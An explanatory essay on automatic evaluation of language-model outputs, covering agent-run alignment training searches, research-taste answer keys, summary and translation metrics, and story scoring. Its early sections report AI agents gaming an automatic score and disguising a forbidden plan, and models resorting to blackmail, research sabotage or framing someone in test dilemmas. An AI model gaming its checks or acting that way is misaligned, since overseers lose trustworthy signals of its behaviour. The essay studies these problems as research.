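A task is measurable here if researchers settled the scoring procedure beforehand and could run it repeatedly without human readers. The task doesn't need an answer key. For some benchmarks a program checks the output against a rule, and for others a model judge grades free text or a whole conversation.

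For each failure, five agents built on Claude Opus 4.8 worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. They read the literature, proposed training methods and tried them on small open models, with about half an hour of training on one processor for each attempt. They could not copy the behaviour of a stronger model. After each attempt, a separate program calculated how much of the possible improvement the method had achieved on each of three to five benchmarks:

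share of the gap closed = (new score − original score) / (1 − original score)

A rise from 0.6 to 0.8 closes half the gap. The agents' overall score was the geometric mean of the shares closed on each benchmark, which is zero if any of them is zero. A method that closed half the gap on two benchmarks and none on a third would have an arithmetic mean of 33% but a geometric mean of 0. Chen and colleagues chose the geometric mean so that an agent couldn't succeed by fixing the behaviour on only one benchmark.

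For all ten failures, the top method beat the untrained model on the benchmarks the agents had optimised and on another they never saw. The gains mostly held up in Petri, an auditing tool that simulates adversarial conversations, and on models up to 4.7 times as large. When the agents optimised only one benchmark, the improvement did not generalise.

Chen and colleagues also compared the agents with 28 researchers, who had worked in AI safety for an average of 2.5 years. The researchers had up to eight hours to develop an idea, and proposed 30 ideas for seven of the failures. The best agent method beat the best human idea on all seven, after an average of 6.4 hours of searching. The comparison favors the agents. They could see their scores and try again, while the researchers could submit an idea only once. The agents' result is also the best of roughly 150 attempts, so some of it is luck.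 And on three of the seven failures, no human idea both passed the checks on general ability and scored above zero. Because the score was a geometric mean, an idea could score zero if it failed to improve a single benchmark, and its author had no chance to fix it.

The experiment does show how useful an automatic score is to whoever is searching. An agent cost about $4 an hour, against $150 for a researcher, and could test dozens of ideas without anyone judging them by hand. An automatic score also encourages cheating, which Chen and colleagues caught in 39 of 1,601 attempts. In 26 of those, an agent resubmitted the same method hoping for a luckier score, and in others it imitated the benchmark's format or disguised a forbidden plan.

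In an early trial on a much stronger model, Claude Sonnet 5 wrote training data for an unfinished version of Claude Opus 4.8. With about 2,400 examples, the model reached 65% on a Petri audit of the ten failures, against 72% for the released model, which had Anthropic's full alignment training. That is impressively close for so little data, but the full training covered far more than this audit, which was the search's only target. The researchers tested the small models for damage to general ability only in mathematics, college-level knowledge and instruction-following, so they would have missed an effect on, say, the quality of the letters a model writes.

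*Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) describes a case at Anthropic in which training improved a model's test score but not its general behaviour. The test put models in fictional dilemmas where they could pursue their goals by blackmail, sabotaging research or framing someone for a crime. Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved in 22% of the trials. The researchers generated tens of thousands of similar dilemmas and trained the model on about 10,000 transcripts in which the assistant had behaved well, but the rate fell only to 15%.

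They then had the assistant in the transcripts explain its ethical reasons, and the rate fell to about 3%, then to about 1% with nearly three times as much of this data. But training on dilemmas like those in the test did not reduce misbehaviour on separate automated audits. Claude Sonnet 4.5, a released model whose training included such dilemmas, almost never resorted to blackmail in the test, yet it misbehaved far more often in unfamiliar situations than Claude Opus 4.5, whose training did not include them. Kutasov and colleagues call this kind of training risky because developers lose a warning sign while most of the underlying problem remains.

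The researchers got better results from a different dataset, in which a user facing an ethical dilemma asks for advice and the assistant gives a careful answer. Training on 3 million tokens of this material matched the result that had taken 85 million tokens of test-like dilemmas, and the model also did better on a broad audit. Claude had rewritten each answer to fit Anthropic's constitution, a document on how Claude should behave. When the researchers skipped that step, the rate of misbehaviour rose from about 1% to 19%. So the best training material they found for a measurable alignment task was good answers to open-ended requests for advice.

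The two studies' results are fairly consistent. Gains carried over when Chen and colleagues' agents had to improve several varied benchmarks at once, but not in Kutasov and colleagues' first attempts, which drew on one kind of scenario. Both studies suggest that a single alignment score is a poor target, but neither shows that more scores would cover failures nobody has thought to test.

### Fuzzy tasks and answer keys made in advance

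Deciding what a set of test results implies about a model is a task with no answer key. Bowkis and colleagues place research tasks on a scale from crisp to fuzzy. Crisp tasks, such as writing a mathematical proof or the code for an experiment, have clear criteria and answers that experts reliably agree on. Fuzzy tasks lack clear criteria, and reasonable experts may disagree about the answers.

Many fuzzy tasks are still easy to supervise. People can correctly judge whether a picture shows a bus, even though nobody can write down the exact criteria. Bowkis and colleagues worry about "hard-to-supervise fuzzy tasks", which lack clear criteria and on which human judgement is also systematically flawed. By this division, the letter is fuzzy but fairly easy to supervise, at least for its sender, who can tell whether it sounds right. The advice about leaving a job is harder to supervise, because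 bad advice can sound sensible for a year.

They argue that alignment research depends heavily on hard-to-supervise tasks. Researchers can't safely give a powerful model the chance to cause a disaster and watch what it does. Instead, they have to use proxies, such as honesty tests and experiments on weaker models, and judge how much the results tell them about the powerful model. They also have to combine the evidence. Five tests that each miss a dangerous model 20% of the time would all miss it about once in 3,000 cases if their errors are independent, but one time in five if they all fail on the same models. Researchers have to judge where the true rate falls between those figures, and they have no past disasters to calibrate that judgement against.

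Bowkis and colleagues argue that human feedback doesn't solve this, because training a model to win reviewers' approval removes only the errors that reviewers notice. Later experiments corrected the mistake about the aether in physics, but in alignment the correction might come only after a company has released a dangerous model.

Wei's partial reply is that people can often make answers easier to check by doing some work once, before scoring starts. An answer key makes it trivial to check answers to a competition problem, and a good set of test cases makes it quick to check code. An editor could do the same for the 1,000-word text by listing the points that must stay when it is cut, which is a simple rubric. Wei concedes that preparation sometimes helps only a little. If the task is to name a Dutch footballer, a list of famous ones makes checking easier, but a correct answer may not be on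 it.

An answer key is only as good as the judgement of the people who write it, and people's judgement of research proposals is unreliable. In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) tried to build a key for choosing between AI safety proposals. Ten researchers scored 135 model-written proposals from 1 to 5, with four researchers assigned to each group of three proposals. They then discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores.

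Before the discussions, the researchers' preferences agreed with those of others only 53% of the time, barely better than chance. Agreement was 68% among judgements that researchers had revised after discussion and were strongly confident in. Baig and colleagues then kept only the pairs in which one researcher's scores differed by at least two points, and limited how often any proposal could appear, which left 92 pairs with an estimated agreement of 77%. They got a usable answer key largely by discarding the comparisons on which experts were unsure or saw little difference, and good judgement may well matter most in those comparisons.

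Frontier models matched the key between 41% and 60% of the time, and the best, Claude Fable 5, was only narrowly above chance. It scored 69% on the 74 pairs whose proposals answered different questions, which implies that it got only about a quarter of the other 18 right. In those 18, both proposals answered the same question, and models tended to prefer the one that answered it more directly, although they were instructed not to focus on this. Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol scored near chance, although both were among the strongest models on general tests of AI agents. With so few pairs, each model's score is uncertain by about ten percentage points in either direction, so small differences between models mean little.

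One reader of the *TASTE* post on the forum LessWrong objected that the researchers and the models both had too little time, since the researchers spent about ten minutes on each proposal and the models wrote little and couldn't search the web. The schedule in the paper supports the ten-minute figure. A more serious limitation is that nobody carried out the proposals. The answer key records only which proposal experienced researchers preferred, and on a hard-to-supervise task a model could disagree with them and be right.

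*TasteVal* (Sherburn, 2026) measures research judgement by results instead. The model gets a fixed problem in AI development and designs a series of experiments, which a separate coding agent carries out. Its score depends on how much computing it needs to match the best human expert on that problem. Claude Opus 5.5 needed less than half as much, an estimated advantage of 2.3 times (95% confidence interval 1.15 to 4.37), and a run cost about a thirtieth of an expert's.

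So models beat experts at the part of research judgement that has a measurable result but trail them at the part that only other experts can score, as verifier's law predicts. The evidence is thin, because TasteVal has only eight tasks, the two benchmarks cover different fields, and Baig and colleagues tested earlier models than Opus 5.5. Sherburn also counts picking interesting problems as part of research taste, but TasteVal doesn't test this because it gives every participant the same problem. To build an answer key for it based on results, researchers would have to carry out both proposals in each pair and then decide which finding mattered more, and they would probably disagree about that too.

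## Information transformation: scoring summaries, edits and translations

The argument's second premise, that open-ended tasks are hard to score automatically, is weakest for information transformation. A program scoring a shortened letter can compare it with the original, but it has nothing to compare a story with. Requests to transform information make up a large share of everyday use, so a good automatic score for them would weaken the argument considerably, even if stories still couldn't be scored this way.

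### Counting shared words

The simplest metrics count the words that the output shares with a reference text. ROUGE, the usual metric for summaries, has several versions, of which ROUGE-1 counts single words:

precision = shared words / words in the output

recall = shared words / words in the reference

ROUGE-1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Suppose a newspaper reports on a council meeting, and the reference summary is "The council rejected the plan." One model writes "The council approved the plan", which is wrong but shares four of its five words with the reference. Both sentences have five words, so precision, recall and ROUGE-1 are all 0.8. Another model correctly writes "Councillors voted the proposal down", which shares only the word "the" with the reference and scores 0.2.

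Counting longer runs of words doesn't help. ROUGE-2 counts pairs of neighbouring words. The false summary shares two of its four pairs with the reference ("the council" and "the plan") and scores 0.5, while the true one shares none and scores 0.

BLEU, the classic metric for translation, combines runs of different lengths:

BLEU = brevity penalty × (p₁ × p₂ × p₃ × p₄)^(1/4)

Here p₁ is the share of the output's single words that also appear in the reference, p₂ is the share of its two-word runs, and so on up to four. All four are precisions, so a system could score well by outputting only the words most likely to match. The brevity penalty prevents this. It is 1 for an output at least as long as the reference and e^(1 − r/c) for a shorter one, where r is the reference's length and c the output's. An output half as long as the reference keeps only 37% of its score. Neither sentence about the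 council shares a three-word run with the reference, so both get a BLEU of zero. Researchers usually pool the counts over a whole test set to avoid such zeros.

A related metric, chrF, counts matching runs of letters, so "Councillors" gets some credit for containing "council". But "approved" still lowers the score only slightly, because all these metrics treat it as one wrong word among several right ones.

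*Compression, transduction, and creation* (Deng, 2021) gives a similar example from an article about a man named McConaughey, a fan of his old university's American football team. A summary that wrongly calls him a soccer fan scores 0.8, while one that correctly gives his graduation year scores 0.17. The second summary is also flawed, because it leaves out what the reference treats as the main point. So a low score can mean that a summary is worded differently from the reference, as with the councillors, or that it covers the wrong content, and the score doesn't show which.

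### Metrics that look past the wording

BERTScore replaces exact matches with degrees of similarity. A language model converts each word into a list of numbers that reflects its meaning in context, and the metric pairs each word with the most similar word in the other text. This lets "proposal" match "plan". It is less helpful for distinguishing "approved" from its opposite, because words with opposite meanings often appear in the same contexts and can get similar numbers.

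Other metrics learn from human ratings, much as a reward model does. *Findings of the WMT25 Shared Task on Automated Translation Evaluation Systems* (Lavie, Hanneman and colleagues, 2025) reports tests of many of them for WMT, an annual conference on machine translation. One of the best known, COMET-22, takes the source, the translation and the reference, and predicts the score a person would give. Its developers trained it largely on ratings from the 2017 to 2019 conferences, so it learned mostly from the mistakes systems made then. A related metric, COMETKiwi, predicts the score without a reference.

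Checks of factual consistency also don't use a reference, and instead test whether the source supports the output. Some use a model trained to judge whether one text follows from another. Others generate questions and compare the answers found in the summary with those found in the source. If the question is what the council did with the plan, the answer is "approved" in the false summary and "rejected" in the article, so the check catches the error that barely lowered the ROUGE score. But a summary that reads only "The council met on Tuesday" would pass, even though it omits the council's decision.

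### Compression, transduction and creation

*Compression, Transduction, and Creation* (Deng, Tan and colleagues, 2021), the paper behind Deng's explainer, classifies text-generation tasks by how the amount of information changes between input and output, which can help show which checks a task needs. In compression, such as summarising, the output contains less information than the input. In transduction, such as translating or changing the style, it contains the same amount. In creation, such as conversation or storytelling, it contains more. Shortening the letter to an old friend is compression and translating it is transduction, while an edit may be either or both.

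Their common measure is information alignment. The alignment from text A to text B gives each word of A a number between 0 and 1, the confidence that B supports that word. The direction matters. Aligning the output to the source exposes additions, and aligning the source to the output exposes omissions. Deng builds a measure for each kind of task from these numbers:

| Kind of task | Quality | How to compute it |
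|---|---|---|
| Compression | Consistency | Average alignment from output to source |
| Compression | Relevance | Consistency × average alignment from reference to output |
| Transduction | Preservation | Product of the average alignments in both directions, divided by their sum |
| Creation | Engagingness | Total alignment from output to input and background material |
| Creation | Groundedness | Total alignment from output to background material |

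A perfect translation has an average alignment of 1 in both directions, so its preservation is 1/2, the highest possible value. If a translation invents nothing and drops half the source, the alignments are 1 and 0.5, and preservation falls to 1/3. The measures for creation use totals instead of averages, so a reply can score higher by adding more supported information. Invented details add nothing to the score, so these measures suit a chatbot discussing an encyclopedia article better than they suit fiction.

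Relevance is the only measure in the table that needs a reference. Each statement in a summary can be checked against the source text, but somebody has to decide beforehand which statements belong in the summary. Deng found that traditional reference-based metrics did fairly well on relevance and poorly on consistency. Having the source therefore helps more with scoring translations, which should keep everything, than with scoring summaries.

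Averages also hide rare but serious errors. If one wrong verb in a 100-word summary makes it falsely report that the council approved the plan, the summary's consistency score falls by no more than 0.01. A more accurate alignment model would detect the wrong verb more reliably, but the verb would still count for only a hundredth of the average.

### News summaries that readers preferred

A metric that misjudges single sentences can still rank systems correctly over a large test if the systems write in similar ways and the metric's mistakes cancel out. Summarisation researchers relied on this, and treated a gap of five or more ROUGE points between two systems as a fair sign of which one readers would prefer. But Goyal, Li and Durrett (2022), in *News Summarization and Evaluation in the Era of GPT-3*, found that readers preferred a system that scored about seven points lower.

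"News Summarization and Evaluation in the Era of GPT-3" compared news summaries from three models. An instruction-trained version of GPT-3 was given only a request such as "summarise in three sentences". BRIO had been trained to imitate the summaries in a standard dataset, and T0 had been trained on many tasks, including standard summarisation datasets. For each of 100 recent CNN articles and 100 recent BBC articles, three readers chose the best and worst of the three summaries. By majority vote, GPT-3's summary was the best for 58% of the CNN articles, compared with 36% for BRIO's. For the BBC articles, GPT-3's was the best for 57%, and T0's came second with 30%.

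On the standard test sets, ROUGE gave the opposite ranking. GPT-3 scored 24.7 out of 100 on CNN articles and BRIO scored 31.4, using ROUGE-L, which is based on the longest sequence of words a summary shares with the reference summary. On the BBC dataset, GPT-3 scored 20.6 and BRIO 41.0.

The reference summaries were much of the problem. The CNN references were bullet points published with the articles, and the BBC references were the articles' own first sentences, which the dataset's creators had removed and used as summaries. BRIO, unlike GPT-3, had learned to write in these styles. Similarly, of four datasets, T0 outscored GPT-3 only on the three it had been trained on. ROUGE was therefore partly measuring how well a model had learned each dataset's style.

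Consistency checks did no better, giving GPT-3's summaries low accuracy scores on most of the datasets, although Goyal and colleagues rarely found errors when they read the summaries. Developers had trained some of these checks on the same reference summaries, which they treated as accurate, and had tested others only on older systems. In general, the metrics gave lower scores to systems that departed further from the article's wording, which a good summariser often has to do.

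The study has some weak points. Readers voted on articles from 2022, while the scores come from older ones. GPT-3 also wrote longer sentences (23 words on average for CNN, compared with 16 for BRIO), and readers may have liked the extra detail. The readers also often disagreed. All three chose GPT-3's summary on fewer than 30% of the articles, and at least one chose BRIO's on more than 60% of the CNN articles. The overall preference for GPT-3 is clear, but no single score could have matched all three readers on most of these articles.

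Within a year, researchers were using language models as graders. *Human-like Summarization Evaluation with ChatGPT* (2023) reports that ChatGPT's scores sometimes matched human scores more closely than existing metrics did, but depended heavily on the wording of the prompt.

### Translation systems trained on the score

Translation provides the best evidence on current metrics, because WMT's organisers score the same outputs with both programs and people every year. In 2025 they evaluated 60 systems. Bilingual annotators, many of them professional translators, marked the errors in each passage for 16 language pairs, and for 14 of those pairs they then scored the passage from 0 to 100.

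The organisers first published an automatic ranking, which for most languages averaged the scores of several learned metrics and model judges. Kocmi, Avramidis and colleagues (2025), in *Preliminary Ranking of WMT25 General Machine Translation Systems*, warned that this ranking might favour systems that re-rank, which means writing several translations and keeping the one a metric scores highest. Shy-hunyuan-MT came first in all of the 16 language pairs except English to Bhojpuri.

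Shy-hunyuan-MT did less well in the human scores. *Findings of the WMT25 General Machine Translation Shared Task* (Kocmi, Artemova and colleagues, 2025) reports that Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro was in the top group for 14 of the 16 language pairs. Shy-hunyuan-MT was statistically level with the best translation in only two, Italian and Korean. Its developers had trained it by reinforcement learning, using a learned metric and a model judge as the reward, and both were closely related to the metrics in the automatic ranking.

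The most extreme case was Egyptian Arabic. Annotators gave Shy-hunyuan-MT 3.2 points out of 100 and GPT-4.1 77.0, though the automatic ranking had put Shy-hunyuan-MT well ahead. Many systems wrote Modern Standard Arabic, the formal written language, instead of Egyptian Arabic. Kocmi and colleagues think that metrics that don't use a reference translation would probably fail to detect this, because they usually have no information about which language the translation should be in.

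Shy-hunyuan-MT was still a good system, and the best of the small, open ones in ten language pairs, so training on the metrics probably didn't ruin it. The comparison also can't show by itself that the training caused the gap, since the top system in a noisy ranking tends to fall when measured again. In a better test, Lavie and colleagues measured how well each metric's ranking of systems agreed with the human ranking, where 1 is perfect agreement. They then repeated this with only the systems that were very unlikely to have trained on a metric, mainly general language models and public translation services.

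| Metric | All systems | Systems unlikely to have trained on metrics |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 as judge | 0.849 | 0.840 |
| chrF | 0.789 | 0.786 |
| BLEU | 0.770 | 0.769 |
| COMET-22 | 0.709 | 0.770 |
| COMETKiwi | 0.526 | 0.551 |
| A model that reads only the source text | 0.509 | 0.495 |

COMET-22 improved by six points, while BLEU and chrF, word-overlap metrics that few developers now train against, barely changed. If the smaller set had simply been easier to rank, those two should have improved too. The best explanation is that COMET-22 was overrating systems whose developers had trained against it or a similar metric. Lavie and colleagues advise developers not to evaluate a system with any metric used in its training.

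The model in the last row of the table is a useful baseline because it is not given the translation it scores. With all systems included, COMETKiwi performed only slightly better than this baseline.

Measuring a translation's overlap with a reference worked surprisingly well in 2025. On individual passages, chrF, which uses this method, agreed with people's ordering of two translations 55% of the time, with ties as a third possible answer, compared with 54% for COMET-22 and 49% for GPT-4.1. Lavie and colleagues aren't sure why, but they suggest harder and longer passages and a wider range of languages as possible reasons. Overlap is also probably a fairer test of translations than of summaries, since two good translators will share more words than two good summarisers. But the reference is not always the best translation available, and human translations were in the top group for only six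 of the 15 language pairs that had them. A metric that rewards closeness to the reference will give a lower score to a translation that improves on it.

### How far the gap has narrowed

By 2026, model judges had overtaken overlap metrics on single passages as well. *Hy-MT3* (2026), a report from Tencent's Hunyuan team, reproduces the main results of that year's WMT comparison of metrics. Google's Gemini 3.6 Flash, judging without a reference translation, scored 0.924 at ranking systems, and its scores for individual passages had a correlation of 0.736 with people's scores. The corresponding figures were 0.890 and 0.601 for chrF, and 0.862 and 0.610 for COMET-22.

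These numbers don't show how much metrics improved in a year, because the human scoring and the measures of agreement had changed. The references had changed too. According to the task description from WMT (2026), the 2026 references were machine translations that people had edited or a program had selected. A metric like chrF may therefore have given higher scores to systems that resembled the ones that produced the references.

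Tencent's judge, TransRubric, marks each error by type and severity before giving a score, and did slightly better than the plain Gemini judge on single passages (0.744). The team also compared it with ten professional annotators on Chinese and English texts. Experts revised the annotators' scores and averaged them to make an answer key. TransRubric picked the same translation as the key in 59.9% of pairs, compared with an average of 54.7% for the annotators, even though the key was based on their scores. Three of the ten annotators agreed with the key more often than TransRubric did.

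On this test, a program agrees with the consensus at least as well as a typical careful reader does, which is roughly the standard that, according to premise 2, programs can't meet. The standard is low, though, because the readers agree so little with each other. The ten annotators' scores for a translation typically differed by about 16 points, while TransRubric's varied by about 3 between runs. TransRubric is therefore more consistent than a group of people, but this doesn't make its scores more valid.

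The standard also requires scores to stay trustworthy once developers train against them, and COMET-22 failed this requirement in 2025. Tencent wants to use its metric to guide the development of its models as well as to measure them, which risks the same problem. The team's published TransRubric scores already show a hint of bias. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash is one of the two judges behind those scores, and in its reasoning mode it also got the highest average score of any system. It came fourth under a different judge.

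Metrics have other uses where this matters less. Guttmann, Fraś and colleagues show in *CompactQE* that open models with fewer than 30 billion parameters can score translations, mark the errors and suggest corrections, and that they rank systems better than traditional learned metrics. A translation agency could run one on confidential documents. Comparing scores between languages is riskier. *XQ-MEval* (2026) tested nine metrics on translations of controlled quality and found that they give some languages higher scores than others for the same quality, so an average over many languages can rank the wrong system first.

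WMT's organisers have become less willing to let automatic metrics decide which systems people evaluate. In 2025 an automatic ranking selected the systems for human evaluation, usually about 18 per language pair, so annotators may never have seen a system that the metrics underrated. For the next round, WMT (2026) planned to have people evaluate every system except obvious failures.

### Omissions, invented facts, length and edits

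Length is the easiest quality to score. Goyal and colleagues only had to count sentences to find that GPT-3 kept to the requested number 98% of the time.

Omissions are also fairly easy to detect in translation, where nothing should be left out. Kocmi and colleagues tested this on a large version of COMETKiwi by cutting good translations short. The complete translations scored 0.55, the first three-quarters 0.45, the first half 0.38 and the first quarter 0.32. Omissions are harder to detect in a summary, because it is supposed to leave out most of the source.

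Programs can find many invented or distorted facts, but they are better at detecting that a text contains an error than at locating it. In the 2025 tests, Lavie and colleagues found that metrics were still much worse than people at marking the exact words in error and judging how serious the error was. The metrics could also misjudge fluent text that was unrelated to the source.

An editor should also leave good passages alone. Lavie and colleagues tested this by asking systems to correct flawed translations with as few changes as possible, and measured the gain in quality per change. The systems often improved the translations but struggled to keep their changes small, and their corrections often moved further from what a human translator had written. For the letter, a program could easily detect that a model had changed 40% of the words when the user asked it to fix the spelling. It would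 be much harder to determine automatically whether the writer would welcome a particular change.

### Emphasis, tone and the reader

What a summary should emphasise depends partly on who asks for it. A user can specify some of this, for example by asking for a summary that focuses on one person in the article, and a program can check that the summary names that person. When Goyal and colleagues set this task, readers preferred GPT-3's summaries to those of a specialised model 70% of the time, though both would have passed that check. GPT-3 tended to give the context first and then turn to the person.

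Human scorers can miss tone too, if they only look for errors. In 2025, translations of literary texts got higher scores than translations of news, social media posts or speech. Kocmi and colleagues suggest that a translation without technical errors may score well even if it loses the author's voice or is less enjoyable to read. The literary texts may also have been easier to translate, since the organisers hadn't selected them for difficulty.

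One researcher also tried to give credit for good writing in the Serbian translations, rereading 40 documents in nine versions and marking "rewards", passages that departed from the English wording but kept the meaning and sounded entirely natural. GemTrans, which was in the middle of the official ranking, had the most, at 5.7% of its words, against about 4.2% for the human translator and 3.5% for Gemini. Its official score was reasonable because it also made many grammatical errors, but the score didn't reflect what it did best. The rewards were one person's judgement of a small sample, and nobody has yet shown that a program could mark the same passages.

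Fitness for a particular reader is harder still, because a faithful output may have to depart from the source. Argese, Lisena and Troncy (2026), in *Hallucination or Creativity*, built a system that retells scientific papers as stories for readers with different backgrounds, and a metric called StoryScore to evaluate them:

StoryScore = 0.3 × coverage + 0.2 × BERTScore + 0.2 × cleanliness + 0.1 × titles + 0.1 × no repetition + 0.1 × no invented names

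Coverage is the share of the paper's vocabulary that appears in the story. Cleanliness means the model hasn't copied its instructions into the text. The titles component compares the section headings with the planned outline, and the last component checks the story for people and organisations that the paper doesn't mention. Argese and colleagues chose the weights by hand after reading outputs, and they have not yet tested whether the total agrees with readers' ratings.

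None of the six components takes the intended reader into account. Coverage, which has the largest weight, even lowers the scores of texts that suit some readers, since a story for a twelve-year-old should avoid most of a paper's vocabulary. Argese and colleagues acknowledge that coverage may penalise heavy simplification.

Researchers scored 76 stories and found that extra training raised the system's average score from 0.560 to 0.787. Nearly nine-tenths of that gain came from cleanliness, which rose from 0.011 to 1 because the model stopped printing its instructions. BERTScore rose only from 0.780 to 0.815, and the score for invented names got slightly worse. The researchers also read the stories and found the new ones denser, better controlled and easier to read, but these improvements accounted for little of the increase in the average score.

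The researchers also tried several more ambitious ways to detect false statements. A small model used as a judge flagged statements as invented when they were in the paper. GPT-5.1 came closer to human judgement but flagged harmless background that the paper hadn't spelled out. Another detector compared names, acronyms and numbers in the story with the most similar sentences in the paper. It flagged as false one story's comparison of a system called HERMES to the Greek messenger god, but missed that the same story expanded FM as "flash memory" instead of "foundation models". No threshold gave stable results, so they left this detector out of StoryScore and kept the simple check for invented names.

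## Storytelling: scoring work with no right answer

Someone who asks for a story supplies only a sentence or two, unlike someone who wants a text shortened or translated, so the model invents nearly everything the reader will like or dislike. If any open-ended task is hard to score automatically, storytelling should be.

### Why a fixed score fails

Stories break all three of the assumptions that Shen and Guestrin identified behind the usual metrics.

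Stories have no useful reference text to be scored against. *What Makes a Good Story and How Can We Measure It?* (Yang and Jin, 2024), a survey of story evaluation, recommends scoring stories on the qualities people value rather than only comparing them with a reference. An experiment in *Can Good Writing Be Generative?* (Chakrabarty and Dhillon, 2026) shows how little a reference helps. The experiment gave models a summary of a passage from a published book and asked for a new version in the author's style. The author's own passage is an ideal reference, but the models' versions had ROUGE-L scores of only about 0.16 to 0.23 against it, even though trained writers preferred the prose of one of these models to their colleagues' work.

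Readers often disagree about open-ended work. *Artificial Hivemind* (Jiang, Chai and colleagues, 2025) collected 25 ratings for each of 750 responses to open-ended requests, and 25 preferences for each of 500 pairs of responses. On some pairs, the raters split almost evenly among all the possible answers. Adding more raters would make the average more precise but wouldn't remove this disagreement.

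Jiang and colleagues also found that reward models and model judges matched the average human rating less well both when readers disagreed and when the responses were of similar quality. Any scorer would show at least part of that drop, because the average ratings of responses that are about equally good differ mostly by noise, which even a perfect judge couldn't predict.

A story about a boy who finds out he is a wizard and goes to boarding school would have been more original in 1960 than it is now, even if every word were the same, so a program can't measure originality from the story alone.

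### Criteria that pull against each other

Researchers usually score a story on several criteria. *Do Language Models Enjoy Their Own Stories?* (Chhun, Suchanek and Clavel, 2024) uses six drawn from the social sciences. Relevance is how well the story matches the request, and coherence is how much sense it makes. Empathy is how well the reader understands the characters' emotions, and surprise is how surprising the ending is. Engagement is how much the reader engages with the story, and complexity is how elaborate it is.

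Suppose a user asks for a story about a baker who can't sleep. One model begins:

> Marta had not slept through a night since the funeral. At three she went down, lit the oven and made the rye loaf her husband had liked, which nobody else in the village would buy.

Another begins:

> On Tuesday the bread began to snore. By Thursday the whole street was asleep, the priest halfway through his sermon, and only the baker, who had sold his sleep to the yeast for a better crust, was left to count the loaves.

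One reader might score the two openings like this, judging surprise by what has happened so far:

| Criterion | Marta | The snoring bread |
|---|---|---|
| Relevance | 5 | 4 |
| Coherence | 5 | 3 |
| Empathy | 5 | 2 |
| Surprise | 2 | 5 |
| Engagement | 4 | 4 |
| Complexity | 2 | 5 |
| Total | 23 | 23 |

Marta's story wins by 28 to 25 if empathy counts double, and the story about the snoring bread wins by the same margin if surprise does. The texts don't determine which weights are right. It is also hard to raise one score without lowering another. If the second story explained the bargain with the yeast in its opening line, it would make more sense from the start but be less surprising.

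Readers agree about some criteria more than others. Chhun and colleagues measured agreement among human raters on a scale where 1 is perfect. It was highest for complexity (0.56) and relevance (0.48), and lowest for coherence (0.29) and surprise (0.28). Raters agreed less about coherence than about engagement (0.46), which is odd because whether a story makes sense seems more a matter of fact than whether it is engaging. The coherence figure is also very uncertain, with a margin of error of 0.28 either way. Yang and Jin list surprise, empathy, interestingness and character development, but not coherence, as the more subjective criteria.

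### Two hundred stories and eleven criteria

In *The Limits of Automatic Evaluation of Creativity in Large Language Models* (August 2026), Tutone, Franceschelli and Musolesi compared several kinds of automatic score with readers' opinions. They took 100 stories from WritingPrompts, a Reddit forum where one user suggests a premise and others write the story. They divided 100 other premises from the forum among five models (Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5.2, Mistral Large 3 and DeepSeek-V3.2), each of which wrote 20 stories of 200 to 500 words.

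The raters were 115 volunteers, ranging from professors to people who had never used a language model. They read the stories without knowing who or what had written them, and scored each from 1 to 5 on authenticity, effectiveness, elaboration, fluency, flexibility, novelty, originality, surprise, usefulness, value and overall creativity. They completed 441 readings, about 2.2 per story.

The readers rated the human and model stories about equally. Creativity averaged 3.16 for the human stories and 3.27 for the models' stories, a difference that could easily be chance. The clearest difference was in elaboration, where the models led by 3.54 to 3.17. They even led on authenticity, which the raters' instructions defined as a genuine and personal voice, by 3.50 to 3.27. With eleven comparisons, though, one result that strong could well be luck.

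Tutone and colleagues then scored the stories with seven automatic metrics and calculated each metric's rank correlation with the readers' scores. A rank correlation is 1 if two measures put the stories in the same order, 0 if the orders are unrelated, and negative if they tend to be opposite.

| Metric | What it measures | Correlation with readers' scores |
|---|---|---|
| Creativity Index | How little of the wording already appears on the web | 0.07 with creativity, at most 0.11 with anything else |
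| Perplexity | How unexpected a language model finds the words | Weakly negative, strongest with effectiveness (−0.23) |
| Sentence diversity | How much the sentences differ in meaning | Mostly negative |
| Adjusted distinct words | Variety of vocabulary, corrected for length | Weakly negative with surprise, originality and value |
| Grammatical compression | Repetition in the order of nouns, verbs and so on | 0.29 with elaboration, the highest of all |
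| Template rate | Share of words in recurring grammatical patterns | Negligible or weak |
| Templates per token | Density of those patterns | Weakly negative with surprise, originality and value |

The Creativity Index is the only one presented as a measure of creativity as a whole. For each length L from 5 to 12 words, a program calculates the share of the story's words that don't belong to any run of L or more words found in a web collection of about 1.4 trillion tokens. It then adds up the eight shares. A story that shares no run of five words with the collection gets the maximum score of 8. The score measures only how new the wording is, so an old story told in new wording can still score high.

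Perplexity has a similar problem as a measure of surprise. A perplexity of 10 means that a language model's predictions of the next word are, on average, as uncertain as a choice among ten equally likely words. A plot twist can be written in ordinary sentences, and high perplexity may just reflect awkward prose. This may be why readers tended to prefer stories with lower perplexity.

The researchers also used Meta's Llama 3.3 70B as a judge. It scored each criterion in a fresh conversation so that a high mark for fluency couldn't influence the mark for originality. For six criteria, including originality and creativity, it gave every model-written story the full 5, so nobody could use those marks to choose among the 100 stories. The human stories got somewhat lower marks on all eleven criteria, although the readers had found little difference.

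Tutone and colleagues call this self-preference, but none of the five models that wrote the stories was a Llama. The judge seems to favour model-written prose in general. That is a worse fault for this purpose, because a developer couldn't fix it by using a judge from another company.

The judge's marks did vary for the human stories, but they were only loosely related to the readers' scores. The rank correlation was 0.31 for elaboration, 0.23 for creativity and 0.01 for surprise. Ignoring ties, this means that the judge and the readers put about 65% of pairs of stories in the same order for elaboration, 61% for creativity and 50% for surprise, compared with the 50% expected if the judge guessed.

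These results are less bad than they look, because the readers' scores were noisy. Suppose that two readers' ratings of the same stories have a correlation of 0.2, which is plausible for general readers. The average of 2.2 such ratings would be so unreliable that even a perfect metric would correlate with it at only about 0.6. A correlation of 0.29 is about half of that maximum, though 0.07 and 0.01 are still close to zero.

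Of the 115 raters, 105 were native Italian speakers, and each story was available in both English and Italian. Gemini 3 Pro had translated the human stories, so many raters may have read versions that a model had smoothed out. This could help explain why they rated the two groups alike. The researchers also chose an older model as the judge for its openness. A stronger model, or one trained on readers' choices as in *LitBench*, might do better.

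### Ranking stories and ranking models

Chhun and colleagues found a similar weakness in 2024, with an important exception. They had four language models rate 1,056 stories by people and older story-writing systems on the six criteria. Beluga-13B did best of the four on single stories, with an average rank correlation of 0.25 with the human ratings. ChatGPT and the conventional metrics reached at most 0.18.

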